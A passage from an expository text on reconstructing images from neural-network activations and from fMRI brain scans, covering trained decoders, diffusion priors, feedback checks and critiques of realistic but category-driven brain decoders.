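The decoders often got the colours right, especially for sky, sea, grass and trees. They left some areas grey, such as people in one photograph, and occasionally produced the wrong colour. The descriptions evidently contained enough information about texture and shape to identify grass, and the decoders had learned that grass is green. If the lawn had been blue but equally bright, neither the greyscale version nor the reconstruction would have changed.

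Decoders for all three descriptions typically agreed on the colours, including some wrong ones. All the decoders had learned from the same collection of photographs, so their agreement is no evidence that any of the descriptions measured colour.

Another experiment in the same paper provides much better evidence about colour. Dosovitskiy and Brox took a photograph of a red apple, changed its hue to green and to blue, and decoded each version from AlexNet's last layer, which has one number for each of 1,000 classes. The reconstructions had the right colours. A prior learned from photographs would be unlikely to produce a blue apple, so the colour must have come from the activation.

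Mahendran and Vedaldi's search had lost the colours and positions of objects when reconstructing images from AlexNet's higher layers. The trained decoder recovered both, so the search alone would have given the wrong impression of what these layers contain. The search may have lost the colours because an image with the wrong colours can produce an activation close to the recorded one. The small remaining difference may contain the colour information, and a decoder trained on many examples can learn to use such differences.

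Unlike the search, the trained decoder also has the weakness that it can output somewhat realistic images from vectors that no image produced. Dosovitskiy and Brox found this for the fully connected layers when they replaced real activations with random vectors, drawing each number independently from the values it usually takes.

### From blur to invented detail

In *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016) set out to remove the blur from reconstructed images. They argue that squared error is a poor measure of how similar two pictures look. If a decoder reproduces a pattern of black and white stripes but shifts it by one stripe, every pixel is wrong, and a plain grey image would have a lower error.

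They trained a decoder to minimise a weighted sum of three losses:

- The pixel loss is the squared difference between the reconstruction and the photograph.
- The perceptual loss is the squared difference between the activations that the two images produce in a fixed comparison network.
- The adversarial loss is high when another network, trained at the same time, can tell the reconstruction from a real photograph.

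The adversarial loss acts as a learned prior that rewards the decoder for producing one realistic image, so in the car example it favours red or blue over purple. When Dosovitskiy and Brox left out the perceptual loss, the pictures became sharp but showed objects that were not in the photographs. They explain that any natural-looking image that roughly fits the blurry prediction satisfies the other two losses.

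The perceptual loss reduces this problem by penalizing differences between the features of the output and those of the true image, but only during training, when the true image is available. If two photographs produce the same activation, the trained decoder can't distinguish them, whatever losses it was trained with. Any sharp detail it produces where the photographs differ is therefore a guess for at least one of them.

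A squared-error decoder blurs the areas where the images compatible with the activations differ, so viewers can at least see roughly where those areas are. A decoder trained for realism renders them sharply, so viewers can't identify them from the reconstruction.

### Showing the range of compatible images

Instead of choosing one image, a decoder can show many of those that fit. Nash and colleagues used a density model, which assigns a probability to every possible image given the activation. Their model generates an image one pixel at a time. If *h* is the activation, the probability of the whole image is the product of the probabilities of its pixels, each given *h* and the pixels already drawn:

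p(x | h) = p(x₁ | h) × p(x₂ | x₁, h) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, h) × …

Drawing repeatedly from these probabilities gives different images for the same activation. The same probabilities supply the lower bound on mutual information described earlier.

One of their experiments shows that a single averaged image can hide information a layer has kept. They trained classifiers on handwritten digits that had been randomly moved, rotated and stretched. One classifier used global pooling, which keeps only the strongest response of each feature anywhere in the image. From the layer after the pooling, a squared-error decoder produced little more than a blur. The density model's samples showed digits in many positions, but with the same style and rotation as the original. The layer had lost the digit's position but kept its style and rotation, which no one could tell from the blur.

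Nash and colleagues estimate that global pooling removed about 4.5 nats (6.4 bits) of information, enough to distinguish about 86 equally likely positions. This estimate is the difference between two lower bounds, so it could be too high or too low.

In *Making Sense of CNNs*, Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020) separate what a layer keeps from what it discards. They first train an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image into a code and reconstructs the image from it. The code contains both what the layer keeps and much of what it discards. They then train an invertible network, which can run in both directions without losing information. Given the layer's activation *z*, this network converts the code into a vector *v* that should follow a standard normal distribution and be independent of *z*.

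To generate an image, Rombach and colleagues draw a random *v*, run the invertible network backwards with the recorded *z*, and decode the resulting code. Other values of *v* give other images that should fit the same activation. They interpret what stays constant across the images as information the layer has kept, and what changes as information it has discarded.

The rule is less reliable for constant details, which can come from either the activation or a regularity in the training photographs. If someone applied the method to a greyscale description of a lawn, for example, the grass would probably be green in every sample.

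Variation between samples can also be misleading. If the reconstruction model didn't learn to use a detail that the layer kept, that detail will vary between samples even though the activation determines it.

### Decoders for current image encoders

Recent work applies these methods to general-purpose image encoders such as CLIP, which learns to give a picture and its caption similar vectors, and DINOv2, which learns from images without captions or labels. Diffusion models, which turn noise into images by repeatedly denoising it, provide much stronger priors than the smoothness penalty of 2014.

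Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*, return to the search method but use the diffusion model Stable Diffusion as the prior. At each denoising step, they estimate the finished image, compute its activation in the encoder, and adjust the next step to bring that activation closer to the target. The method requires no training, but one image takes about two and a half hours on a single graphics card.

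They tested the method on 200 photographs with a version of CLIP, and three graduate students rated the results. In about 90% of the ratings, the main objects were at least recognisable. But many pictures were unrealistic, and the average score was about 2.5 out of 4. A better prior evidently doesn't guarantee a natural picture when the picture also has to match an activation very closely.

Other recent decoders use no diffusion model. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) trained decoders with a squared-error loss for several encoders and treated reconstruction quality as a direct measure of how much information each encoder preserves. They mainly compared SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, with its successor SigLIP2, which was also trained on tasks such as captioning images and filling in hidden parts. SigLIP2 gave better reconstructions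 at all four image sizes.

The decoders had the same design and the same training photographs, so the difference must come from the encoders. SigLIP2 may keep more information, or it may keep it in a form that this decoder can use more easily. Allakhverdov and colleagues scored each reconstruction by how similar its CLIP or SigLIP2 vector was to the original's. Scoring with SigLIP2 might favour SigLIP2's own reconstructions, but the ranking was the same with CLIP.

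They also tested whether changing the activations changes the picture in a predictable way. They used about a thousand photographs to calculate a rotation that converts the activations of normal images into those of images with red and blue swapped. When they applied this rotation to the activations of new photographs, the decoder produced those photographs with red and blue swapped. As with the blue apple, the prior can't easily explain this result, because the colours were unnatural.

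Allakhverdov and colleagues ran a similar experiment with greyscale photographs, but its result is easier to misread. They fitted a linear map from the activations of greyscale images to those of the colour originals, and the decoder then produced plausible colours for skin, grass and sky. They conclude that the encoder's activations capture knowledge about the colours of real objects. That may be right, but the map was fitted to pairs of grey and coloured images, so some of that knowledge may come from the map. The colours in a particular reconstruction were still guesses, as they were in 2015.

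*Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (Drexlin, Hense and Dippel, 2026) examines what decoders miss when they use only part of an encoder's output. DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 produce a vector for each patch of the image, plus four extra vectors, called registers, that are not tied to any location in the image. Decoders usually discard the registers. Including them reduced the squared error of the reconstructions by about 3% for both encoders, mainly by improving the overall colour and the detail within the image.

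To check whether the decoder used the registers, Drexlin and colleagues kept the patches from one image and gradually replaced its registers with those of another. In 19 of 20 cases, the reconstruction's brightness moved toward that of the other image. The decoder's weights and the patches stayed the same, so the change must have come from the registers. However, no real image would produce such a mixture, and a decoder may behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

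The gain doesn't prove that the registers contain information that the patches lack. Drexlin and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the registers from the patches. When they used the predicted registers to help decode patches generated by a diffusion model, the images had a better realism score than those from a patch-only decoder. By the data processing inequality, the predicted registers can't add information to the patches, so they probably present the existing information in a form that is easier to decode. Drexlin and colleagues accordingly say that their colour tests measure what a particular readout can access, not the total information in the patches.

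Researchers have also used reconstruction to change an encoder. *Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation* (2026) describes training CLIP further by having a diffusion model reconstruct images from CLIP's activations. One CLIP model's average score on a visual benchmark rose from 19.2 to 33.3. This result suggests that the original activations either lacked some visual detail or contained it in a form that didn't raise the benchmark score.

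### Feeding the reconstruction back in

Researchers can check a reconstruction from an artificial network by running the reconstructed image through the same network and comparing its activation with the recorded one.

Dosovitskiy and Brox's 2016 paper reports both kinds of error for AlexNet's first fully connected layer. In the table, 100% is the error one would get by picking another test photograph at random.

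| Method | Difference from the photograph | Difference from the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Mahendran and Vedaldi's search | 80% | 19% |
| Decoder trained on pixel loss only | 46% | 79% |
| All three losses, AlexNet as comparison network | 55% | 48% |
| All three losses, a different comparison network | 51% | 57% |

The search finds images that produce activations closest to the original one, but these images resemble the photograph least. Very different pictures can thus produce similar activations, so a close match shows only that an image is compatible, or nearly compatible, with the activation.

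By contrast, the decoder trained only on pixels produces the pictures closest to the photographs, but their activations are almost as far from the target as those of a random photograph. Even a perfect decoder of this kind would show some mismatch, because it would output the average of many images compatible with the activation, and that average need not be compatible itself. For example, blending a dog facing left with a dog facing right does not produce a picture of a dog. A mismatch therefore proves that the picture as a whole is not what the activation encodes, but it does not prove that the decoder was badly trained.

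The two decoders with all three losses do fairly well on both measures. One was trained to match activations in AlexNet itself, which gives it an advantage in this check. The other used a network that had learned from videos, and its activation error was still well below the pixel-only decoder's. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on training and testing with the same network.

These percentages are hard to interpret without a reference point. Shirahama and colleagues provide a good one by searching a large collection of photographs for the photograph whose activation is nearest to the target. They used ResNet-50, another photo classifier, to compare their method with RCDM, a diffusion model trained to generate images from activations. The table gives the average squared distance from the target activation.

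| Image | Squared distance |
|---|---|
| Guided search with Stable Diffusion | 8.6 |
| Nearest real photograph | 70.7 |
| RCDM | 277.2 |

RCDM produced plausible pictures, but looking up the nearest existing photograph would have matched the activations much better. The original photographs would have matched them exactly, so at least some of what RCDM's pictures showed must have been wrong, though nobody could have told this from how realistic they looked.

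Shirahama and colleagues kept the image that best matched the recorded activation at any point in each search. They didn't use the true image to choose it, so this selection doesn't weaken the evidence.

Nash and colleagues applied a similar check to their density model. For a classifier of small colour photographs, samples based on the fully connected layer produced activations that were on average 0.74 from the target, while the nearest training image's activation was 0.53 away. The network has no noise, so a perfect model's samples would all have matched the target activation exactly. Some of the variety in the samples was therefore due to decoder error and not to information that the layer had lost. For the first convolutional layer, the samples were about ten times closer to the target than the nearest training image was, so they are a much better guide to what that layer keeps.

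A generated image can match an activation closely and still be hard to interpret. In one of Shirahama and colleagues' examples, the target activation came from a photograph of a grey fox. The generated image's CLIP activation matched it very closely, but viewers couldn't recognise a fox in the image. Another image showed a wolf with impossible anatomy. Shirahama and colleagues suggest that CLIP's activations may depend little on how an animal's body fits together.

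Alternatively, the small remaining difference in activation may separate a real fox from the strange image. One could test this by comparing what CLIP does with the two images, for example by checking which captions it matches to them. If it matches both to "grey fox" with equal confidence, the difference has no effect on that task.

### Recoverable and used information

The captions would test whether a network uses the information that a decoder recovers. No reconstruction can show this, because a decoder is a separate program, often with millions of weights of its own, and it may extract details that the rest of the network ignores.

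The decoder recovered the colour of the apple from AlexNet's last layer, which outputs scores for object classes. When Dosovitskiy and Brox set the five largest scores to zero, the reconstruction stayed much the same, so most of the information was in the pattern of scores for unlikely classes. The classifier's top answer depends little on most of the scores that carry the colour.

Changing the apple's hue did change AlexNet's predictions, so earlier layers must have used colour. Information can affect one step of a computation and then remain in later activations without affecting anything else.

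In the handwritten-digit classifier without global pooling, the digit's position was still recoverable just before the final layer, although the correct answer doesn't depend on it. Nash and colleagues suggest that this may explain the classifier's slightly lower accuracy, because the final layer had to learn to ignore position.

To test whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see how the rest of the network responds. Swapping colours in an encoder's activations, or replacing its registers, shows only that the decoder responds to the change. Researchers would also have to pass the altered activations through the later layers, or through another system that normally relies on the encoder.

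Rombach and colleagues describe a way to test what a network is sensitive to by editing its input image. They train another invertible network to separate the autoencoder's code into factors such as whether a person is smiling. They can then alter one factor, decode the result and give the new image to the original network. If its output changes, the network is sensitive to that factor, provided the edit changed nothing else in the image.

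### Defining representation by recoverability

Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, argue that recoverability is enough. Under their definition, an activation *h* represents a signal *s* if a chosen readout π, which is their term for a decoder, recovers *s* from it:

h represents s if and only if s = π(h)

For Onoo and colleagues, what an activation represents doesn't depend on what caused it. They contrast this view with causal accounts, which they associate with the philosopher Jerry Fodor, in which a neural state represents the stimulus that produced it. Such accounts have trouble with mistakes. If someone mistakes a rope for a snake, the rope caused the brain activity, but the person's experience is of a snake. Onoo and colleagues can say that the activity represents a snake because the person reports seeing one.

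Their definition also allows many activations to represent the same image. To find out how many, they added random noise to activations from VGG19, a 19-layer photo classifier, and searched for the image that best fitted each noisy activation. They measured the change by correlation distance, which is one minus the correlation between the original and noisy activations. In the lower layers, they recovered images almost perfectly at distances of up to 0.7. At a distance of 0.7, the correlation is only 0.3 and, by their formula, the noise has about ten times the variance of the original activation.

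Much of this striking result follows from redundancy. VGG19's first layer computes 64 numbers for each pixel, or about 21 for each of the pixel's three colour values. If the layer copied each colour value 21 times, and each copy had independent noise, averaging the copies would cut the noise variance by a factor of 21.

The search also has a prior that removes noise. Onoo and colleagues generated their images with Deep Image Prior, a method that uses an untrained network whose structure favours smooth, natural-looking pictures. They tested its effect by adding noise directly to the pixels, without a classifier, and the method tolerated an average distance of 0.32. They correctly conclude that the prior alone can't explain the higher figures for VGG19.

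But the prior and redundancy together might explain them. The table compares the average distances that Onoo and colleagues measured with a rough estimate for a layer that only copies the image, decoded with the same prior.

| Layer | Numbers per colour value | Estimate for pure copying | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| First layer of block 1 | 21.3 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| First layer of block 2 | 10.7 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
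| First layer of block 3 | 5.3 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| First layer of block 4 | 2.7 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

The estimate assumes that the prior tolerates the same amount of noise after the copies are averaged. Real layers don't copy pixels, so the close agreement in the first layer may be partly luck. But a layer that copied the image would do about as well as VGG19's first layer without analysing it. Onoo and colleagues also attribute their result to redundancy and demonstrate the effect with a model of 100 neurons that respond to a single number. The measured distance is therefore better evidence of how redundant a layer is than of how richly it represents the image.

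The prior can also make a layer appear to represent less than it does. When Onoo and colleagues used images of random noise, the tolerated distance was zero in every layer. Yet VGG19's first layer has far more numbers than the image and probably preserves noise about as well as photographs. A likely explanation is that Deep Image Prior does not readily produce noise, so the readout fails even though the layer contains the information.

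The opposite failure is more serious for the definition. Onoo and colleagues avoided pretrained generators because these could introduce biases from their training data. That was sensible for the experiment, but the definition doesn't require it. The definition requires a readout to recover at least two different signals correctly, which excludes only the most trivial readouts, such as one that always outputs the same picture.

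In the earlier example, a cell signals only "bright" or "dark", and a decoder turns these signals into a detailed image of a beach or a street. The cell passes this test if both scenes are among the possible stimuli. Under the definition, its "bright" response then represents the beach in full detail, and if a snowfield also causes that response, the cell misrepresents the snowfield as a beach. It would be much simpler to say that the cell signals brightness and the decoder adds the other details.

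A causal account avoids this result because the parasols had no effect on the cell beyond their brightness. A functional account such as Ruth Millikan's also avoids it. On that account, a state's content depends on what the state does for the parts of the system that use it, and those parts can get at most one bit from the cell, whatever pictures an outside decoder produces. Onoo and colleagues say that their framework also draws on functional theories. That is reasonable when the readout is a person's own report, as with the rope and the snake, but harder to accept when it is a search procedure that VGG19 never runs.

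They could reply that representation is always relative to a readout, so a different decoder would give the cell different content. This makes the definition consistent, but "the activation represents a beach" then means only that a particular decoder outputs a beach. To say something about the activation, one would also need to know how much the decoder's output improves when it receives the activation, which is what usable information measures.

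The choice of readout matters most when there is no stimulus to compare the reconstruction with. Onoo and colleagues apply their definition to dreams. If a decoder trained on waking brain activity outputs a dog during sleep, they say, the sleeping brain represents a dog. But Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder produced somewhat realistic pictures even from random vectors, and a stronger generator could produce a convincing dog from such vectors. The dreamer's own account on waking would be better evidence than the decoder's output that the sleeping brain represented a dog.

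## Generative image models applied to brain scans

Many decoders of human brain activity now include a generator that powerful. Most use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by a few seconds. The scanner produces a number for each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue. Each voxel contains so many neurons that fMRI data are much coarser than recordings of spikes from individual ganglion cells.

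Researchers commonly use the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), for which eight people each viewed up to 10,000 photographs. It contains up to 30,000 responses per person, which is a lot for fMRI but far fewer than the number of images used to train diffusion models. Developers therefore use the scans to learn a mapping from brain activity to the inputs of a pretrained model, which generates the image.

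### How a scan becomes a picture

The usual decoder has two parts. A translator maps voxel activity to features, the numbers an artificial neural network uses to represent an image. A generator then turns those features into an image. Researchers fit the translator to brain scans, but the generator is trained only on images and text.

Two decoders from 2023 became the main test case for this approach. Yu Takagi and Shinji Nishimoto developed one, and Furkan Ozcelik and Rufin VanRullen developed the other, called Brain-Diffuser. Both work in roughly the same way:

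1. Artificial networks compute two kinds of features for each training photograph. Layout features describe its colours and coarse structure. CLIP text features describe its content, and come from five captions that people wrote for it.
2. A linear regression learns to predict both kinds of features from the scans.
3. For a new scan, the regression predicts the features without using the photograph or its captions.
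4. The predicted layout features produce a rough first image.
5. A diffusion model redraws that image, guided by the predicted CLIP features.

Takagi and Nishimoto used Stable Diffusion as the generator. Brain-Diffuser uses a different diffusion model and also predicts CLIP features computed from the photograph itself. The results looked realistic. More than 60 news outlets covered Takagi and Nishimoto's study, according to CiNet (2023), the institute where they worked.

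In steps 3 to 5, only the scan depends on what the person saw, so the diffusion model can add detail but no information about the photograph.

### A dataset with new categories

Shirakawa and colleagues reran both decoders on one NSD participant, using the developers' published code. Brain-Diffuser reproduced most of the content and layout of the test photographs. Takagi and Nishimoto's decoder did slightly worse than in the original paper, but still captured the content.

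Shirakawa and colleagues then tried Deeprecon, a smaller dataset designed to test decoders on unfamiliar pictures. Its 50 test photographs come from different categories than its 1,200 training photographs. It also has 40 artificial test images, including simple geometric shapes. Deeprecon had no captions, so they had crowd workers write five for each training photograph.

On Deeprecon, both decoders still produced realistic pictures, but these looked much less like what the person had seen. Even when the person had looked at a plain geometric shape, the decoders generated a realistic scene.

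An older decoder, iCNN (2019), did well on both datasets. It translates scans into activations from the intermediate layers of VGG19, then searches for an image that matches them, much as Mahendran and Vedaldi did. It also uses a pretrained generator to keep the image natural-looking. Since iCNN learned from the same 1,200 photographs, a shortage of training data doesn't by itself explain why the other two failed.

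The comparison isn't entirely neutral, because two of the researchers behind the reanalysis, Kei Majima and Yukiyasu Kamitani, also helped develop iCNN, and the iCNN team collected Deeprecon. Shirakawa and colleagues also used only one person's scans from each dataset and compared the reconstructions mainly by eye. Still, none of this easily explains why a decoder would produce a realistic scene in place of a simple shape.

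### Pictures from shuffled scans

Takagi and Nishimoto generated five pictures for each test photograph, used image-recognition networks to find the one most similar to the photograph, and presented that one. Selecting a picture by comparing it with the photograph can add information that didn't come from the brain.

To test what the selection could achieve alone, Shirakawa and colleagues took each voxel in the NSD test data and randomly reassigned its values among the photographs. The shuffled scans contained no information about which photograph the person had seen. They used these scans first for only the layout features, with real scans for the text features, and then for both. Both times, keeping the best of five images gave convincing matches.

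Figures of reconstructed images show examples rather than a success rate, and convincing examples can arise by chance. With 40 equally common categories, five random pictures per photograph would include the right category about 12% of the time, so a test set of 1,000 photographs would provide about 120 matches to choose from.

This is a good reason to disregard pictures selected by comparison with the true photograph. It doesn't show that the real scans contributed nothing, because that would require comparing success rates for real and shuffled scans. Ozcelik and VanRullen didn't select their pictures this way. In a later report, one of the two teams generated five pictures per photograph and showed three of them, chosen at random.

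### Forty clusters

Random guesses succeed so often partly because the NSD photographs are less varied than their number suggests. Shirakawa and colleagues plotted the photographs' CLIP text features with UMAP, a method that places similar items close together on a flat map. They saw about 40 clusters and could describe each with a single word, such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis". The training and test photographs largely fell into the same clusters.

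The number 40 is approximate, because the researchers counted the groups by eye and UMAP can make groups look more separate than they are. But they also used a measure of visual similarity to find the training photographs closest to individual test photographs, and the closest ones often had the same subject and nearly the same layout.

Shirakawa and colleagues next tested whether the translator could distinguish a test photograph from the training photographs. They compared the features predicted from each test scan with the true features of the test photograph and all 8,859 training photographs. With Brain-Diffuser's CLIP features, the test photograph was the best match in almost 0% of cases. The VGG19 features used by iCNN did moderately well.

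The CLIP translator can score near zero even if it extracted some information. If it always found the right one of 40 equally large categories and then guessed within that category, it would have 5.3 of the 13.1 bits needed to identify the photograph, but would pick the right one only about 0.5% of the time. The test does show that the predicted CLIP features lack the detail that distinguishes one photograph of a giraffe from another.

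Shirakawa and colleagues also removed one cluster at a time from the training data and tested the translator on photographs from that cluster. As a control, they trained it on the same number of photographs drawn from all clusters. They counted a prediction as correct if it was closer to the average features of the photograph's own cluster than to those of any other. When that cluster was missing from training, accuracy was often 0%, because the predictions were closer to other clusters.

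Random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time, so a score of zero suggests that something biased the predictions away from the correct answer. Yet the same predictions often scored above chance in pairwise identification, where a prediction needs only to be closer to the true photograph than to one other test photograph. If the person saw a giraffe and the translator predicts a zebra, the animal is wrong, but the prediction is still closer to the giraffe than to a kitchen.

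### Output dimension collapse

The algebra of the translator explains why it struggles with new categories. Both decoders use ridge regression, which is the regression of the linear retinal decoders with an added penalty on large weights. Put the training scans in a table R and the features of the training photographs in a table Y, with one row per photograph in each. The fitted weights are

W = (RᵀR + λI)⁻¹RᵀY

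where λ sets the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. For a new scan *r*, the predicted features are

ŷ = Wᵀr = YᵀR(RᵀR + λI)⁻¹r

Everything to the right of Yᵀ multiplies out to a list of numbers, *m*, with one number for each training photograph. So

ŷ = Yᵀm = Σ mᵢyᵢ

where yᵢ contains the features of training photograph *i*. The new scan affects only the weights mᵢ. Whatever the person sees, the prediction is a weighted sum of the features of the training photographs.

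Any fixed proportion between features in the training photographs therefore also holds in every prediction. For example, if one feature measures how much sea a photograph shows, another measures how strongly it suggests a surfboard, and the two are equal in every training photograph, they will be equal in every prediction. When a person looks at an empty sea, the translator can't predict sea without also predicting a surfboard, even if the two are clearly distinguishable in the scan.

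Clusters cause a less strict version of the same problem. The centres of 40 clusters differ from their average in at most 39 independent directions. Predictions can also vary in other directions, because photographs within a cluster differ from one another, but these differences are smaller and the regression can predict little of them from noisy scans. Shirakawa and colleagues call this confinement "output dimension collapse". They suspect that nonlinear translators may be even more prone to it, though the derivation covers only linear ones.

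Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) show in *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* that this collapse can happen without clusters. The features of 1,200 training photographs span at most 1,200 directions, but the VGG19 features in their tests consist of about a million numbers. No regression of this kind can do better than the weighted sum of training features closest to the true features, which researchers can calculate without brain data.

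In Deeprecon, this best possible prediction had 70% of the squared error of the prediction from real scans for the natural test photographs, and 40% for the artificial shapes. With the same training photographs, even perfect scans could therefore have removed at most 30% of the error for natural photographs. Much of the failure came from limits on what the translator could output rather than from information missing in the brain.

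A translator can avoid the collapse by using a different set of voxels to predict each feature, as iCNN does. When Otsuka and colleagues tried this on Deeprecon, it reduced the error only modestly for VGG19 features and gave no advantage for CLIP features. They attribute much of the remaining error to noise in the scans. The choice of voxels therefore probably does not fully explain iCNN's better results. Its features and its search for a matching image may also contribute.

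### The recovery check

Even perfect decoding of image features from brain activity would not have let the two diffusion decoders reproduce the photographs' appearance. Shirakawa and colleagues ran a "recovery check", which gave each generator a photograph's true features instead of features decoded from brain activity. The diffusion decoders produced pictures with similar content but a clearly different appearance, while iCNN closely reproduced the photographs.

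They also tested each kind of feature in Brain-Diffuser separately. The layout features gave a close copy of the photograph, but the CLIP features gave pictures that differed from it substantially. This is unavoidable for the text features, because a caption such as "a man riding a wave" fits many photographs. The generator may cause some of the difference for CLIP features computed from the photograph itself. Running the generated picture back through CLIP would help test this.

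Reconstructing an image from its true network features, instead of features decoded from brain activity, is an easy way to find a limit on fidelity that better scans can't remove. But a good result doesn't prove that the features alone determine the picture, because a stronger prior makes recovery easier. Shirakawa and colleagues got reasonable reconstructions from VGG19 up to about the 11th of its 19 layers by adjusting pixels directly, up to the 13th with Deep Image Prior, and up to the 15th with a pretrained generator. The network was the same each time, so the improvement came from the prior.

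### Classification plus invention

Shirakawa and colleagues conclude that the realistic pictures result largely from the translator classifying the scan into a category from the training data and the diffusion model supplying the rest. The results on new categories and simple shapes fit this explanation well. But Shirakawa and colleagues tested only two decoders, both with linear translators and guided by CLIP text features. They say only that other decoders evaluated solely on NSD could have the same problem.

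Even Brain-Diffuser may do more than classify images, since its layout features seem to add information beyond the category. *Towards Interpretable Visual Decoding with Attention to Brain Representations* (Feng, Adeli et al., 2025) compares versions of Brain-Diffuser for one NSD participant. Without the layout features, the pixel correlation between reconstruction and photograph falls from 0.31 to 0.14, and pairwise identification based on an early layer of AlexNet falls from 96.7% to 85.6%.

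Some of this difference could still come from the category. Beach photographs tend to be bright at the top, for example, so a reconstruction with a typical beach layout would score higher even without any information about the particular beach. Comparing only photographs from the same category would show how much of the layout came from the scan.

Category information is also information. Shirakawa and colleagues accept that pictures based on it are useful for showing what a decoder has extracted about meaning, but they object to calling the pictures reconstructions.

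They also don't think that decoding new kinds of pictures is impossible. In a 2008 study, Miyawaki and colleagues used only 400 random patterns of light and dark squares, each on a 10 by 10 grid, to train separate decoders for the contrast at different places in the grid. By combining these decoders, they reconstructed patterns that weren't in the training set, including crosses and letters. The brain data didn't need to cover all 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns because each new pattern combined parts that the decoders had already learned.

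Simulations by Shirakawa and colleagues suggest that something similar can work with more complex features. They varied only the number of clusters, keeping the training data at 500,000 examples. A linear translator never identified a new cluster when trained on only a few, but it identified new ones as reliably as old ones when trained on enough. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions, not exponentially. For a decoder like this, a smaller but more varied set of photographs could be more useful than a larger set with the same 40 subjects, although real scans are much less tidy than the simulated data.

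*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026), by two members of the group, argues more generally that realism has lost its value as evidence. In its example, 95% of genuine reconstructions look realistic, but so do 90% of spurious ones, so a realistic appearance multiplies the odds that a reconstruction is genuine by only 1.06.

The same group has also criticised a third decoder, from a 2024 study by Koide-Majima, Nishimoto and Majima. In *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2025) report that the study selectively presented its best examples. They found no clear advantage over existing methods in a fair comparison. Kamitani and Shirakawa acknowledge that this reanalysis isn't independent of their group, so tests by other researchers are especially valuable.

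### Newer decoders and missing concepts

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) ran one such test in *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI*. They removed every photograph containing a broad concept, such as animals, from one person's training data, then tested the decoder on photographs containing that concept. They repeated this for 12 concepts and four NSD participants.

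Besides Brain-Diffuser, they tested two newer decoders, MindEye2 (2024) and Brain-IT (2026), which can also learn from the scans of other people, who in this case had seen the missing concept. An object detector then checked whether each reconstruction contained the right object, and the table gives this success rate as object recall. Synthetic scans are simulated responses to photographs of the missing concept. The last column shows pairwise identification with CLIP features, where chance is 50%.

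| Decoder | Recall, concept included | Recall, concept missing | Recall, synthetic scans added | CLIP identification, concept missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-Diffuser | 33.0% | 7.3% | 27.3% | 82.5% |
| MindEye2 | 44.3% | 9.6% | 28.8% | 83.5% |
| Brain-IT | 49.5% | 31.2% | 38.6% | 91.9% |

Brain-Diffuser and MindEye2 lost more than three-quarters of their recall when photographs containing the concept were removed. Removing the same number of photographs without the concept made almost no difference, so the loss wasn't due to having less data. This result supports the criticism by Shirakawa and colleagues and extends it to a decoder they hadn't tested. The decoders would have looked much better if judged by CLIP scores alone.

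Brain-IT did much better, keeping 63% of its recall. That is hard to explain if the decoder can only output categories that appeared in the same person's training scans. However, it may have learned about the missing concept from other participants' scans. A stricter test would remove the concept from every participant's training data.

Kim, Park and colleagues used an encoding model to predict how the person's brain would respond to photographs of the missing concept, then added these synthetic scans to the decoder's training data. Brain-Diffuser's recall on the same test scans rose from 7.3% to 27.3%, even though the training data still contained no real scans of that person viewing the concept. The test scans must therefore have contained information about the missing objects that the original decoder did not use.

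A control experiment on one participant makes it unlikely that the improved decoder simply drew the missing concept more often. Pairing photographs with their matching synthetic scans recovered 64% of the lost recall, while pairing the same photographs with synthetic scans for unrelated pictures recovered only 12%.

In another experiment, the encoding model was trained without anyone's real responses to the missing concept, yet its synthetic scans recovered 41% of the loss. Kim, Park and colleagues attribute this to the pretrained image network inside the encoding model. That network can already describe an animal, so the encoding model only has to learn how the brain responds to such descriptions. A decoder has to learn which scans should produce the description of an animal, and without examples, nothing in its training leads it to produce that description.

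### A decoder without a separate translator

Feng and colleagues built NeuroAdapter, a decoder that feeds activity from 200 patches of the brain's surface into Stable Diffusion without first predicting CLIP features. They acknowledge part of the criticism of earlier decoders, writing that higher scores may come from more powerful generators rather than more faithful decoding.

On Deeprecon, NeuroAdapter reached about 81% in pairwise CLIP identification for photographs from new categories, but only 51% to 53% for artificial shapes. CLIP may compare simple shapes poorly, but identification based on an early layer of AlexNet was also low, at 57% to 63%. Feng and colleagues note that some properties were correct, such as the reddish color of a picture reconstructed for a pink shape. The decoder evidently extracts useful information from scans of new categories, but it doesn't reliably reconstruct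 unfamiliar kinds of images.

NeuroAdapter also generates several pictures and keeps one, but it chooses without using the true photograph. An encoding model predicts the brain response to each candidate, and the decoder keeps the one whose predicted response best matches the real scan. With eight candidates for each scan from one participant, the chosen pictures scored 88.0% in identification with the early AlexNet layer, compared with 84.0% for randomly chosen pictures.

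To test which parts of the brain matter, Feng and colleagues hid the activity of some patches from the decoder. When they hid areas that respond selectively to faces, bodies, scenes or words, CLIP identification fell from 92.0% to 50.4%, almost exactly chance. Hiding the early visual areas reduced it to 74.2%. They had also hidden random patches during training, so such inputs weren't entirely new to the decoder. The diffusion model couldn't produce the right content without the brain signal.

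In the same experiment, identification with the early AlexNet layer also fell, to 55.4%, when the selective areas were hidden, although the decoder still received activity from the early visual areas. Those areas contain a detailed map of the visual field, which Miyawaki and colleagues' local decoders depended on. NeuroAdapter apparently makes little use of that map without the selective areas, so a layout missing from its pictures may still be present in the scan.

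### New pictures for the same brains

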